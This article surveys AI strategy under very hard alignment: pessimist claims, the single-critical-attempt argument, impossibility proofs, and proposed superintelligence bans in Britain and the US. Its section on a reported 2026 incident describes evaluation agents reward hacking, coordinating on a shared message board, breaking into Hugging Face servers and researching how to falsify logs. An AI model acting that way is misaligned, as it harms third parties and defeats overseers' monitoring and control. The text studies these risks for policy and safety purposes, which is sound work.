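# AI strategy if alignment is very hard or cannot be solved in time

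## What it means to say that alignment is too hard

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. The task exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on a large collection of examples and exercises. This training can reward something other than what the developers wanted, and nobody can yet predict from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

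How much harm the gap can do depends on the system. A general agent is an AI system that works across most domains and pursues goals over many steps without human direction. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal definitions vary. Nobody has built ASI. Alignment pessimists think the alignment problem will probably still be unsolved when someone is first able to build it, or that nobody will ever solve the problem. Many of them want a halt, meaning a stop of any length, to work toward ASI.

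### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was measuring its models' hacking skill with the ExploitGym test. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. On 198 of the 898 tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

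Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had turned a shared software store into a message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

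Investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to compute the flag for any task. But in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and the attack seems to have been mainly a search for information about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Early press accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), had instead reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for test answers.

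This is misalignment in a plain sense. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill within set bounds, but the agents pursued a passing score by any available route, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI traced part of it to a training run that had increasingly rewarded attempts to probe test infrastructure. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, and it stopped, but it resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents declined to take part.

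The agents were targeting the scorer, not acting out of malice. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did research ways to falsify their own activity logs, but Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the *Brief independent investigation*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Pessimists worry about the same pattern, in which a system pursues a slightly wrong goal with great ability, occurring in a system that nobody can switch off afterwards.

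### Four different claims

"Alignment is too hard" can mean at least four things, so people who agree with the claim may still disagree about nearly everything that follows from it.

The most sweeping version of the claim is that alignment is impossible in principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in this direction in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that safety researchers assume the problem of controlling highly capable machines is solvable, yet nobody has published a proof "or even rigorous argumentation" that it is, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before investing in it. This argument places the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, but it doesn't establish impossibility, since engineers have built many things without first proving that they could. The stronger conclusion needs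 formal results about what no program or overseer can guarantee, and people disagree about whether those results apply to real AI systems.

A second group thinks alignment is possible but beyond current researchers and methods. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, describes the problem as "likely solvable in principle" but far beyond what today's researchers can manage at the first critical attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that an aerospace engineer's methods start from a design that should work according to known science, and then remove the surprises. However careful those methods are, the engineer would refuse to build a contagious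 virus that safely reverses ageing, because no such design exists for it. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand the inside of a language model less well than biologists understand ageing, so extra caution alone would not be enough.

Another view is that present researchers could solve alignment, but that AI development will outpace them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued an early version of this in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), calling alignment a solvable problem and the research on it "very much not on track". MIRI's policy writing sometimes draws on the same idea. Its *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes a halt as breathing room for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. On this view, effort matters a great deal. Greenblatt, quoted by Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved*, has put the existential risk from misalignment at 7% if governments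 coordinate and invest seriously in safety, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

The remaining claim is that even if developers succeed, they will have no way of knowing it before they release the system. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers must align a superintelligence without testing their techniques thoroughly "in the real conditions that matter". A system that behaves safely only while it is weak would pass the same tests as one that is safe.

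None of this is the consensus among alignment researchers. Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", though he also listed models that had cheated on tests or deceived evaluators. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, judges in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he does not infer that the rest will be easy. Good behaviour in today's models counts against the view that present methods don't work at all, but much less against the view that nobody could verify them in a far more capable system.

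### The argument from a single critical attempt

The reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares return to most often concerns the first system able to overpower humanity. They divide time into a Before, when no AI could kill everyone, and an After, when one system or several together could. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. If development continues, somebody will build an AI system, or a set of systems, that could kill or disempower all humans if it tried.
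2. From then on, survival depends on what those systems are disposed to do, because nobody can stop them.
3. If their dispositions are bad, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.
4. Every safe test happens Before, on systems with no real opportunity to take over.
5. To carry the results across, developers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable and gain real options. They have no reliable one.
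6. Alignment therefore has to work the first time, in conditions nobody has tested, and with present understanding it probably will not.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to disempower humanity a "decisive strategic advantage". He distinguishes the case in which one AI has it alone from the case in which many AIs have it only if they coordinate. Humans could also lose control, he adds, if many systems seek power around the same time without coordinating. He thinks people can and should keep any single system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage by making sure the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist it. But resisting one superintelligent agent may require other superintelligent agents, which could then have collectively the advantage that none of them had alone.

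For that case, Carlsmith suggested denying AI systems the unmonitored channels they would need to coordinate. The Hugging Face incident tested the isolation half of this idea, and the result was discouraging. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and divided up the work. The incident did not test monitoring, because OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the whole approach for a different reason, which is that people would get only one try at a scheme in which superintelligences police each other.

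Critics often answer the step about irreversibility by pointing out that many errors are survivable. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the parts of a project with the whole, and that repair mechanisms can themselves break. For example, the Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update for its battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message.

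The fact that a failure would be irreversible doesn't show that it is likely. Carlsmith observes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a "critical try", since anyone killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake, yet people don't worry about taking one. People also managed to land on the Moon by practising in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's essay uses the example of France, which had one chance to hold off Germany in 1940. A commenter replied that Germany also had one chance, and its plan worked. The argument therefore needs its later steps, about testing, to get from "we cannot retry" to "we will probably fail".

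Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weaker AI to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town. Bob's good conduct shows little, because he knows the townspeople can still throw him out. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, and train it to decline, but they would be training a system gullible enough to be fooled, which a superintelligence would not be. Even a good theory does not guarantee that what works in testing will work in real use. NASA knew the relevant physics of its Mars Observer probe and had tested it on the ground, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993, probably because fuel vapour had built up in its lines over eleven months in zero gravity.

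The main reply is that developers can still get useful practice on weaker systems. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", and Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy for early human-level systems on this idea, arguing that developers can learn to catch and fix a misaligned model even without a solution to alignment. Yudkowsky says that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether developers learn enough from weaker systems.

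The remaining disagreement, as another commenter on the essay noted, is about how much of what works on weak systems will carry over to strong ones. Nobody has measured this, and historical analogies cannot settle it. The July incident offers some evidence about the practice itself. As the reply predicts, it was a real but survivable failure from which OpenAI drew specific lessons, including that its production safeguards cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in a later test. But developers learn from practice only if they respond to it. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

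Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is gloomier about how long the practice will last. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gives her personal impression that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. More concretely, she points out that the agents put little effort into hiding from people and could easily have put in more. Future groups of agents might cover their tracks better, and she is not sure that anyone will get another warning this clear. If she is right, informative failures may stop appearing some time before the first system able to overpower humanity arrives.

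The argument gives good reason to think that nobody can fully verify alignment in advance, but weaker reason to think that alignment will fail. Failure depends on how poorly lessons carry over, which reasonable people estimate very differently.

### What each claim recommends

If alignment is impossible, more time doesn't help, and the only safe course is never to build superintelligence. If the problem is too hard for present researchers, time helps to the extent that it changes who does the research or what they know. That favors making humans more intelligent or halting AI development long enough for a new science to form. If safety work is merely running late, every extra year is valuable. If the difficulty is verification, one answer is to build systems that need less of it. These could be narrow AI, which is competent in only one or a few domains, or tool AI, which responds to requests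 and pursues no goals of its own.

People can hold several of these claims at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. But none of the four establishes whether a halt is achievable, which depends on governments, computer chips and rivalry between states. A person could consistently believe that alignment is impossible and that nobody will stop developing AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that a ban on AI development would be a one-shot problem too.

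| Claim | Stated by | What would count against it | Strategy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible in principle | Yampolskiy leans this way | A sound argument that people can control a highly capable system | Never building superintelligence |
| It is possible, but beyond present researchers and methods | Yudkowsky and Soares | A theory from today's researchers that predicts how AI systems behave in new conditions | Human intelligence enhancement, or a long halt |
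| It is possible, but will come later than the capability | Aschenbrenner, in 2023 | Safety research that keeps pace with capability | Buying time |
| Developers may achieve it, but cannot verify it before deployment | Yudkowsky and Soares | A well-tested account of how results on weak systems carry over to strong ones | Restricted designs, such as narrow or tool AI |

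## Pauses, conditional prohibitions and permanent bans

How long a halt would need to last depends on why alignment is hard. Proposals come in three kinds. A pause has a fixed or expected end date. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met, such as a scientific consensus that the technology is safe. A permanent ban names no condition for lifting it, although the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

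Halts can differ in what they forbid and whom they bind, as well as in how long they last. A halt might forbid superintelligence, the training of any very large model, or an input such as new data centres. It might bind only the companies that agree to it, everyone in one country, or many countries through a treaty like the one MIRI has drafted.

### Open letters and a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published an open letter to AI developers. Its central request, quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), was that all AI labs pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No such pause followed. The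 request was vague because it gave only a minimum length for the pause, and because no lab could have known for certain whether a system it had not yet trained would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists some of the unlikely allies who signed, including Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

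The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether its two conditions hold. Scientists would have to agree that a system was safe before anyone had fully tested it. If alignment is impossible, no sound consensus will ever form, and the conditional prohibition will work as a permanent ban. If alignment just takes longer, the prohibition could end some time after researchers solve it. Public support is a separate condition, so voters could reject a system that every expert considered safe.

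Other conditions are much easier to meet. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This is a conditional prohibition on an input to AI development. Congress could meet the condition even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment.

In September 2026 some leaders of AI companies proposed measures short of a halt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised them as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter also asks for slower progress, not a stop. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objects that slowing down would do nothing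 about the threat of extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that only a worldwide prohibition would address that threat, though pessimists disagree on this point.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, displace or get around "relevant human authorities". In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft that may differ in detail from Sobel's version, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

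Nobody could safely test a finished system for that power, so the draft intervenes earlier, in three places:

- Ministers would monitor computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. The draft sets no limit on the amount.
- Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving four "precursor skills". These are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
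- Automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the goals or methods of work on other AI systems, would be a crime.

An individual who tried to build superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model, its code and its hardware destroyed. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The prohibition would also bind the Crown, so it would cover the government's own work.

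Under the draft, any activity designed to materially improve one of the precursor skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained a model to be a much better autonomous hacker could therefore face the same penalties as one that set out to build superintelligence.

The draft bill's stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in Britain. It sets no date or test for ending the prohibition, so it belongs among the permanent bans. It also aims at progress toward an international agreement. The bill is unlikely to pass. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government rejects it as not the "right approach" but may take narrower action on national security. Private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without government sponsorship, also rarely become law.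 According to Miotti, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have urged the prime minister to adopt the bill.

### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop the development of other advanced AI.

Press accounts disagree about when the sponsors introduced the bill because the sponsors announced it twice. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, but a press release from his office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that it did not yet have a number.

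The definition of superintelligence changed between the two announcements. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to do so. Under the later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across "most domains" to qualify. The later definition is the one to use, since *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text in nearly the same terms.

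The change narrows the ban considerably, because a model can match ordinary people at a broad range of tasks while remaining worse than them at most things. The newer wording still covers more than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since a system could beat an average person in most domains and fall well short of the best humans. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, however it performs at other tasks.

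The temporary stop would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Stan, it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

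The sponsors call this a pause, but it has no end date and is a conditional prohibition. Its conditions are administrative, which makes its length hard to predict. Regardless of progress in alignment, a president who wanted faster AI development could end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, and the Senate could prolong it for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

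The department would be cabinet-level and take advice from a board of scientists. It would monitor leading AI systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

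Accounts differ on how the bill treats "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. The difference matters because many existing chatbots can deceive a person in some setting, and a literal ban on that ability would remove them from the market.

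By early October 2026, neither the American bill nor the British one had become law. According to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*, the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win both chambers in the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

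### Four ways to define what the law forbids

Legislators have set limits ahead of a technology before. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker recalled the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, long before the science had reached that point. That limit is easy to measure, but superintelligence has no comparable unit. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that peers were told in the same week as the debate that the definition of superintelligence was still a "subject of ongoing debate".

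A good definition of the systems a law restricts would cover every system that people could not stop, and no others. A law can define its target by performance relative to humans, by the computing power used in training, by named dangerous capabilities, or by the method of development. Three hypothetical cases help compare these approaches. One is a model that beats experts at mathematics but fails at long tasks, and so poses little danger of taking over. Another is a small model that takes little computing power to train but is still dangerous. The third is a large group of ordinary agents that are dangerous only together.

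| Definition | Mathematics model that fails at long tasks | Small, dangerous model | Ordinary agents working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance relative to humans | Allows it under "most domains"; may ban it under "a broad range" | Bans it only if it outperforms humans widely enough | Allows them unless the group counts as one system |
| Training compute | Stops it if training passed the limit | Allows it | Ignores how many agents are running |
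| Named capabilities | Allows it unless it has a listed skill | Bans it if it has a listed skill | Bans them if the group counts as one system and has a listed skill |
| Method of development | Bans it only if AI systems directed its development | Bans it only if AI systems directed its development | Bans them only if they came from automated AI research or carry it out |

A definition based on performance is closest to what most people mean by superintelligence, but somebody has to decide which humans and which tasks to compare. The mathematics model might match ordinary people on short exercises in law, translation and programming, yet be unable to finish a week's work in any of them. The 3 September wording could forbid this model, though it would be a useful research tool and pose little threat. A definition based on performance alone would also permit a system that was superhuman only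 at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, which is presumably why the sponsors added the ability to disempower humanity.

The more serious problem is timing, because developers can estimate a model's performance before building it but can't confirm it until afterwards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity gets only one critical attempt at aligning superintelligence, a regulator who waits for that confirmation may be too late, and a department in charge of destroying superintelligence may be unable to do so.

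Training compute avoids this because developers can calculate it in advance. It is the nearest equivalent of the 14-day rule, but a much worse proxy for what people care about. A limit of 10^25 operations would stop a harmless mathematics model that needed more compute and allow a dangerous model that needed less. Developers can stay below a limit by using more efficient methods or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Lowering the limit would catch more dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones.

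Legislators do not agree on the threshold either. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks legislation, reports that S.2938, a Senate bill from 2025, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. Crossing it would also have milder consequences. According to the text on Congress.wiki, S.2938 would let developers deploy such systems if they complied with federal evaluation requirements, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

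Rules based on named capabilities follow the danger more closely than rules based on computing power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have met the British draft's test for hacking, which is the ability to gain unauthorised access independently, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. But a regulator who tested one agent at a time might have missed what the group could do. The draft also refers throughout to "an AI system" without explaining when several agents count as one system, even though Miotti's own article describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems". British courts normally read the singular in a statute as including the plural, so a prosecutor could argue that a group qualifies, but the drafters could easily have settled the question.

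A performance test that counts groups of AI systems could cover a large cloud company's thousands of specialised models, which together may exceed any one person in most domains. A law would therefore need to distinguish groups of agents that share a goal or coordinate their work. A developer may not know whether its agents do so, as shown by the Hugging Face agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

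Lists of capabilities also cover ordinary products. An agent that could run a profitable online shop by itself and earn enough to rent more servers has one of the skills the draft lists, acquiring financial resources. Security companies want models that can break into a client's network with permission, which takes the same ability as breaking in without it. Even the mathematics model might be regulated, because the draft calls for developers to manage abilities that are likely to transfer to a precursor skill, and mathematical reasoning may well help with hacking.

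A list misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. The British requirement that a system act independently also excludes systems that make a human attacker far more effective but never act alone. The American precursor about "uplift" in weapons design covers some of these systems.

The broad British definition is based on power over the authorities rather than a list of skills, so a hacking program that could disable police and army networks but do nothing else might count as superintelligence. Few people would object to banning such a program, but the legal term would then have little to do with intelligence. An earlier proposal, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, used a stricter definition that required a system to be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

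A ban on a method of development can target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive this way. Casar told reporters that his bill targets this process, according to Common Dreams. A regulator can in principle see it happening before a dangerous system exists. However, the ban would not cover human researchers, who might build superintelligence themselves using larger models and better ideas.

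The British draft has a further weakness. It covers AI systems that influence the aims or methods of research which no person has "specified or approved" before each material stage. A company might avoid the clause by having an employee approve every stage, even if the employee understood little of what the AI system proposed. The clause could also cover harmless work. The draft's examples of AI research include generating training data and designing specialised chips, so a tool that built and retrained spam filters without approval at each stage might be covered, with the same penalty as for building superintelligence. A court could spare the toolmaker because the draft is aimed at research that makes superintelligence significantly more likely, but few companies would want to take that risk.

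Both bills therefore combine several definitions. The Sanders and Casar bill uses performance and power for its permanent ban, and compute for its temporary stop. The British draft defines superintelligence by power, then restricts skills and prohibits a method. Combining definitions closes many of the gaps but also forbids more harmless work. This looks sensible to someone who expects a single missed system to be fatal, but much less so to someone who thinks developers could correct the mistake.

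## The case for never building superintelligence

A permanent ban needs a stronger argument than a pause does, because it would rule out superintelligence even after decades of successful safety research. Roman Yampolskiy, its best-known academic defender, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "a pause is not enough". In his view, anyone who builds superintelligence is trying to create a "perpetual safety machine", which must never slip once, however capable the system becomes and whoever attacks it. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

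1. No method can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe.
2. People would have to keep control of it indefinitely.
3. If they lost control, they could not get it back.
4. People can get the main benefits of AI in other ways, and whatever only superintelligence could provide does not justify the risk.
5. So nobody should ever build it.

The case for never building superintelligence needs more than the lack of a guarantee that it would be safe. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft will land safely, and people still fly. The argument must show either that the chance of failure is large or that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable. A proof that certainty is impossible doesn't establish how large the chance of failure is.

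### Proofs that safety cannot be guaranteed

The best-known mathematical argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can take any computer program and its input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument has six steps:

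1. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could take any program and input and say correctly whether running them would harm humans.
2. Pick any program, T, and any input for it. It doesn't matter whether anyone knows if T stops.
3. Write a second program that runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and afterwards runs a routine that does harm humans.
4. The second program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops, so it harms humans exactly when T stops.
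5. Give the second program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
6. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from all programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking a superintelligence would then be as hard as checking every program.

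The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The theorem shows that no single procedure can check every program, but developers need to check only the program they have built. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified complicated software, including an operating system. CSER adds that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

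The theorem also applies too broadly to single out superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use apps routinely. They point out that a related result, Rice's theorem, makes it impossible to decide in general whether a program is superintelligent. A regulator enforcing a ban would face that limit too, and would presumably get round it as a safety researcher would, by examining particular systems. They also accept that approximate checks could have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

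But CSER's reply is less reassuring about the systems that companies build. Engineers can verify an operating system because they wrote it to be verifiable, whereas a neural network comes out of training and nobody specified how it works. Companies also sell agents that write and run their own code, which is close to the design CSER hoped developers would avoid. CSER says that AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice.

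Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle, but checking may take too long in practice. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that verifying safety is "coNP-complete", which would make it one of a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. One dangerous input is enough to prove that a system is unsafe, but proving that it is safe may require checking every possible input. A system that responds to 300 yes-or-no facts has 2^300 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

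Yao's result depends on a stated assumption that a system counts as safe only if somebody proves it harmless on every possible input. Problems this hard in the worst case are often manageable in ordinary cases, and chip designers routinely solve some of them when they check circuits. Yao also argues that perfectly safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a random choice would never find one. But whole numbers also have measure zero on the number line, and people find them easily because they don't search at random.

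Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects many such results but concedes that they describe the worst case, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His more practical objection is that even very rare mistakes become likely at scale. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a dangerous mistake, a system that takes a billion actions a day has about a 63% chance of making at least one that day. He also argues that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe, and cites an experiment in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

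Großmann calls for continuous monitoring, clear responsibility and institutions that can recover from harm, but not for a ban on superintelligence. He criticises MIRI for treating alignment as a problem that researchers solve once before development resumes. His advice suits failures that societies survive, so a pessimist who expects the first serious failure to be unrecoverable can accept nearly all of his evidence and still want a ban.

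### Yampolskiy's trade-off between control and safety

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a broader case. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he distinguishes four kinds of control using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
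- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it judges that a workout would do them good.

He offers a paradox as an argument against explicit control. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no machine can follow every order that people can put into words, but no human can either. A car given such an order could ask what the passenger means without becoming dangerous.

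Yampolskiy's trade-off between control and safety is more serious. A machine that does exactly what it is told is as dangerous as the person giving the orders, while one that overrides bad orders takes control away from people. Machines in between provide some of each but guarantee neither. Yampolskiy claims to show that people cannot have both "with 100% certainty", which is believable but leaves open how much of each they could have.

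He also borrows a theorem from control theory that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence, so they can't control one. But the theorem describes an ideal regulator. Governments regulate economies that they model only roughly, with mixed results, and it is an open question whether mixed results would be good enough with a superintelligence.

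Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against declaring the problem impossible too quickly. A claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguishes mathematical proof from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that", and says he has only ever meant the feeling when he called something impossible. Yampolskiy wants a proof, but his arguments establish impossibility only for perfect control.

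The main disagreement is over how much safety would be enough. In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, so safety that is only probable is useless. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought one in a trillion and two in a trillion were closer, though neither man derived his figures from a theorem.

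*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a standard short of proof. Researchers would treat a claim that a system is safe as a conjecture, and accept it only after it had survived severe attempts to refute it. Other engineers work in much the same way. But the most severe test of a superintelligence would be to give it a real opportunity to take over, and nobody can safely run that test. The mathematics makes it very likely that developers will never have a guarantee of safety, though whether they could have good odds is an empirical question that the proofs don't settle.

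### Control without end

Even a very small risk can add up if it never goes away. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A machine that keeps learning keeps changing itself, and if only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe, it will probably leave them eventually. A commenter replied that humanity also keeps learning and has to control itself, so by the same reasoning, people will destroy themselves even without AI.

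Much depends on whether the risk shrinks over time. If the chance of losing control stayed at 1% a year, people would almost certainly lose it eventually. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of ever losing control would be only about 2%. Control has some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. An aligned superintelligence might help shrink these risks by guarding against changes to its own goals, but every copy and redesign would be another chance for something to go wrong. Nobody currently knows which effect would be larger.

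The Nautilus article *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette* argues that people could not regain control of a superintelligence just by unplugging it, because it would exist in many copies on many servers and would anticipate attempts to cut its power. This is convincing for a system that has already spread, but less so for one that still runs in a single guarded building. Yampolskiy also notes that losing control means people are no longer in charge, not necessarily that they go extinct.

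### Getting the benefits some other way

Yampolskiy would keep much of AI, and on The Great Simplification he recommended narrow tools that solve specific problems without replacing people entirely. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) favours a rule from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which lets developers build systems with one, or perhaps two, of the properties of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, but not all three. Sharpe thinks such tools could still cure diseases and speed up science.

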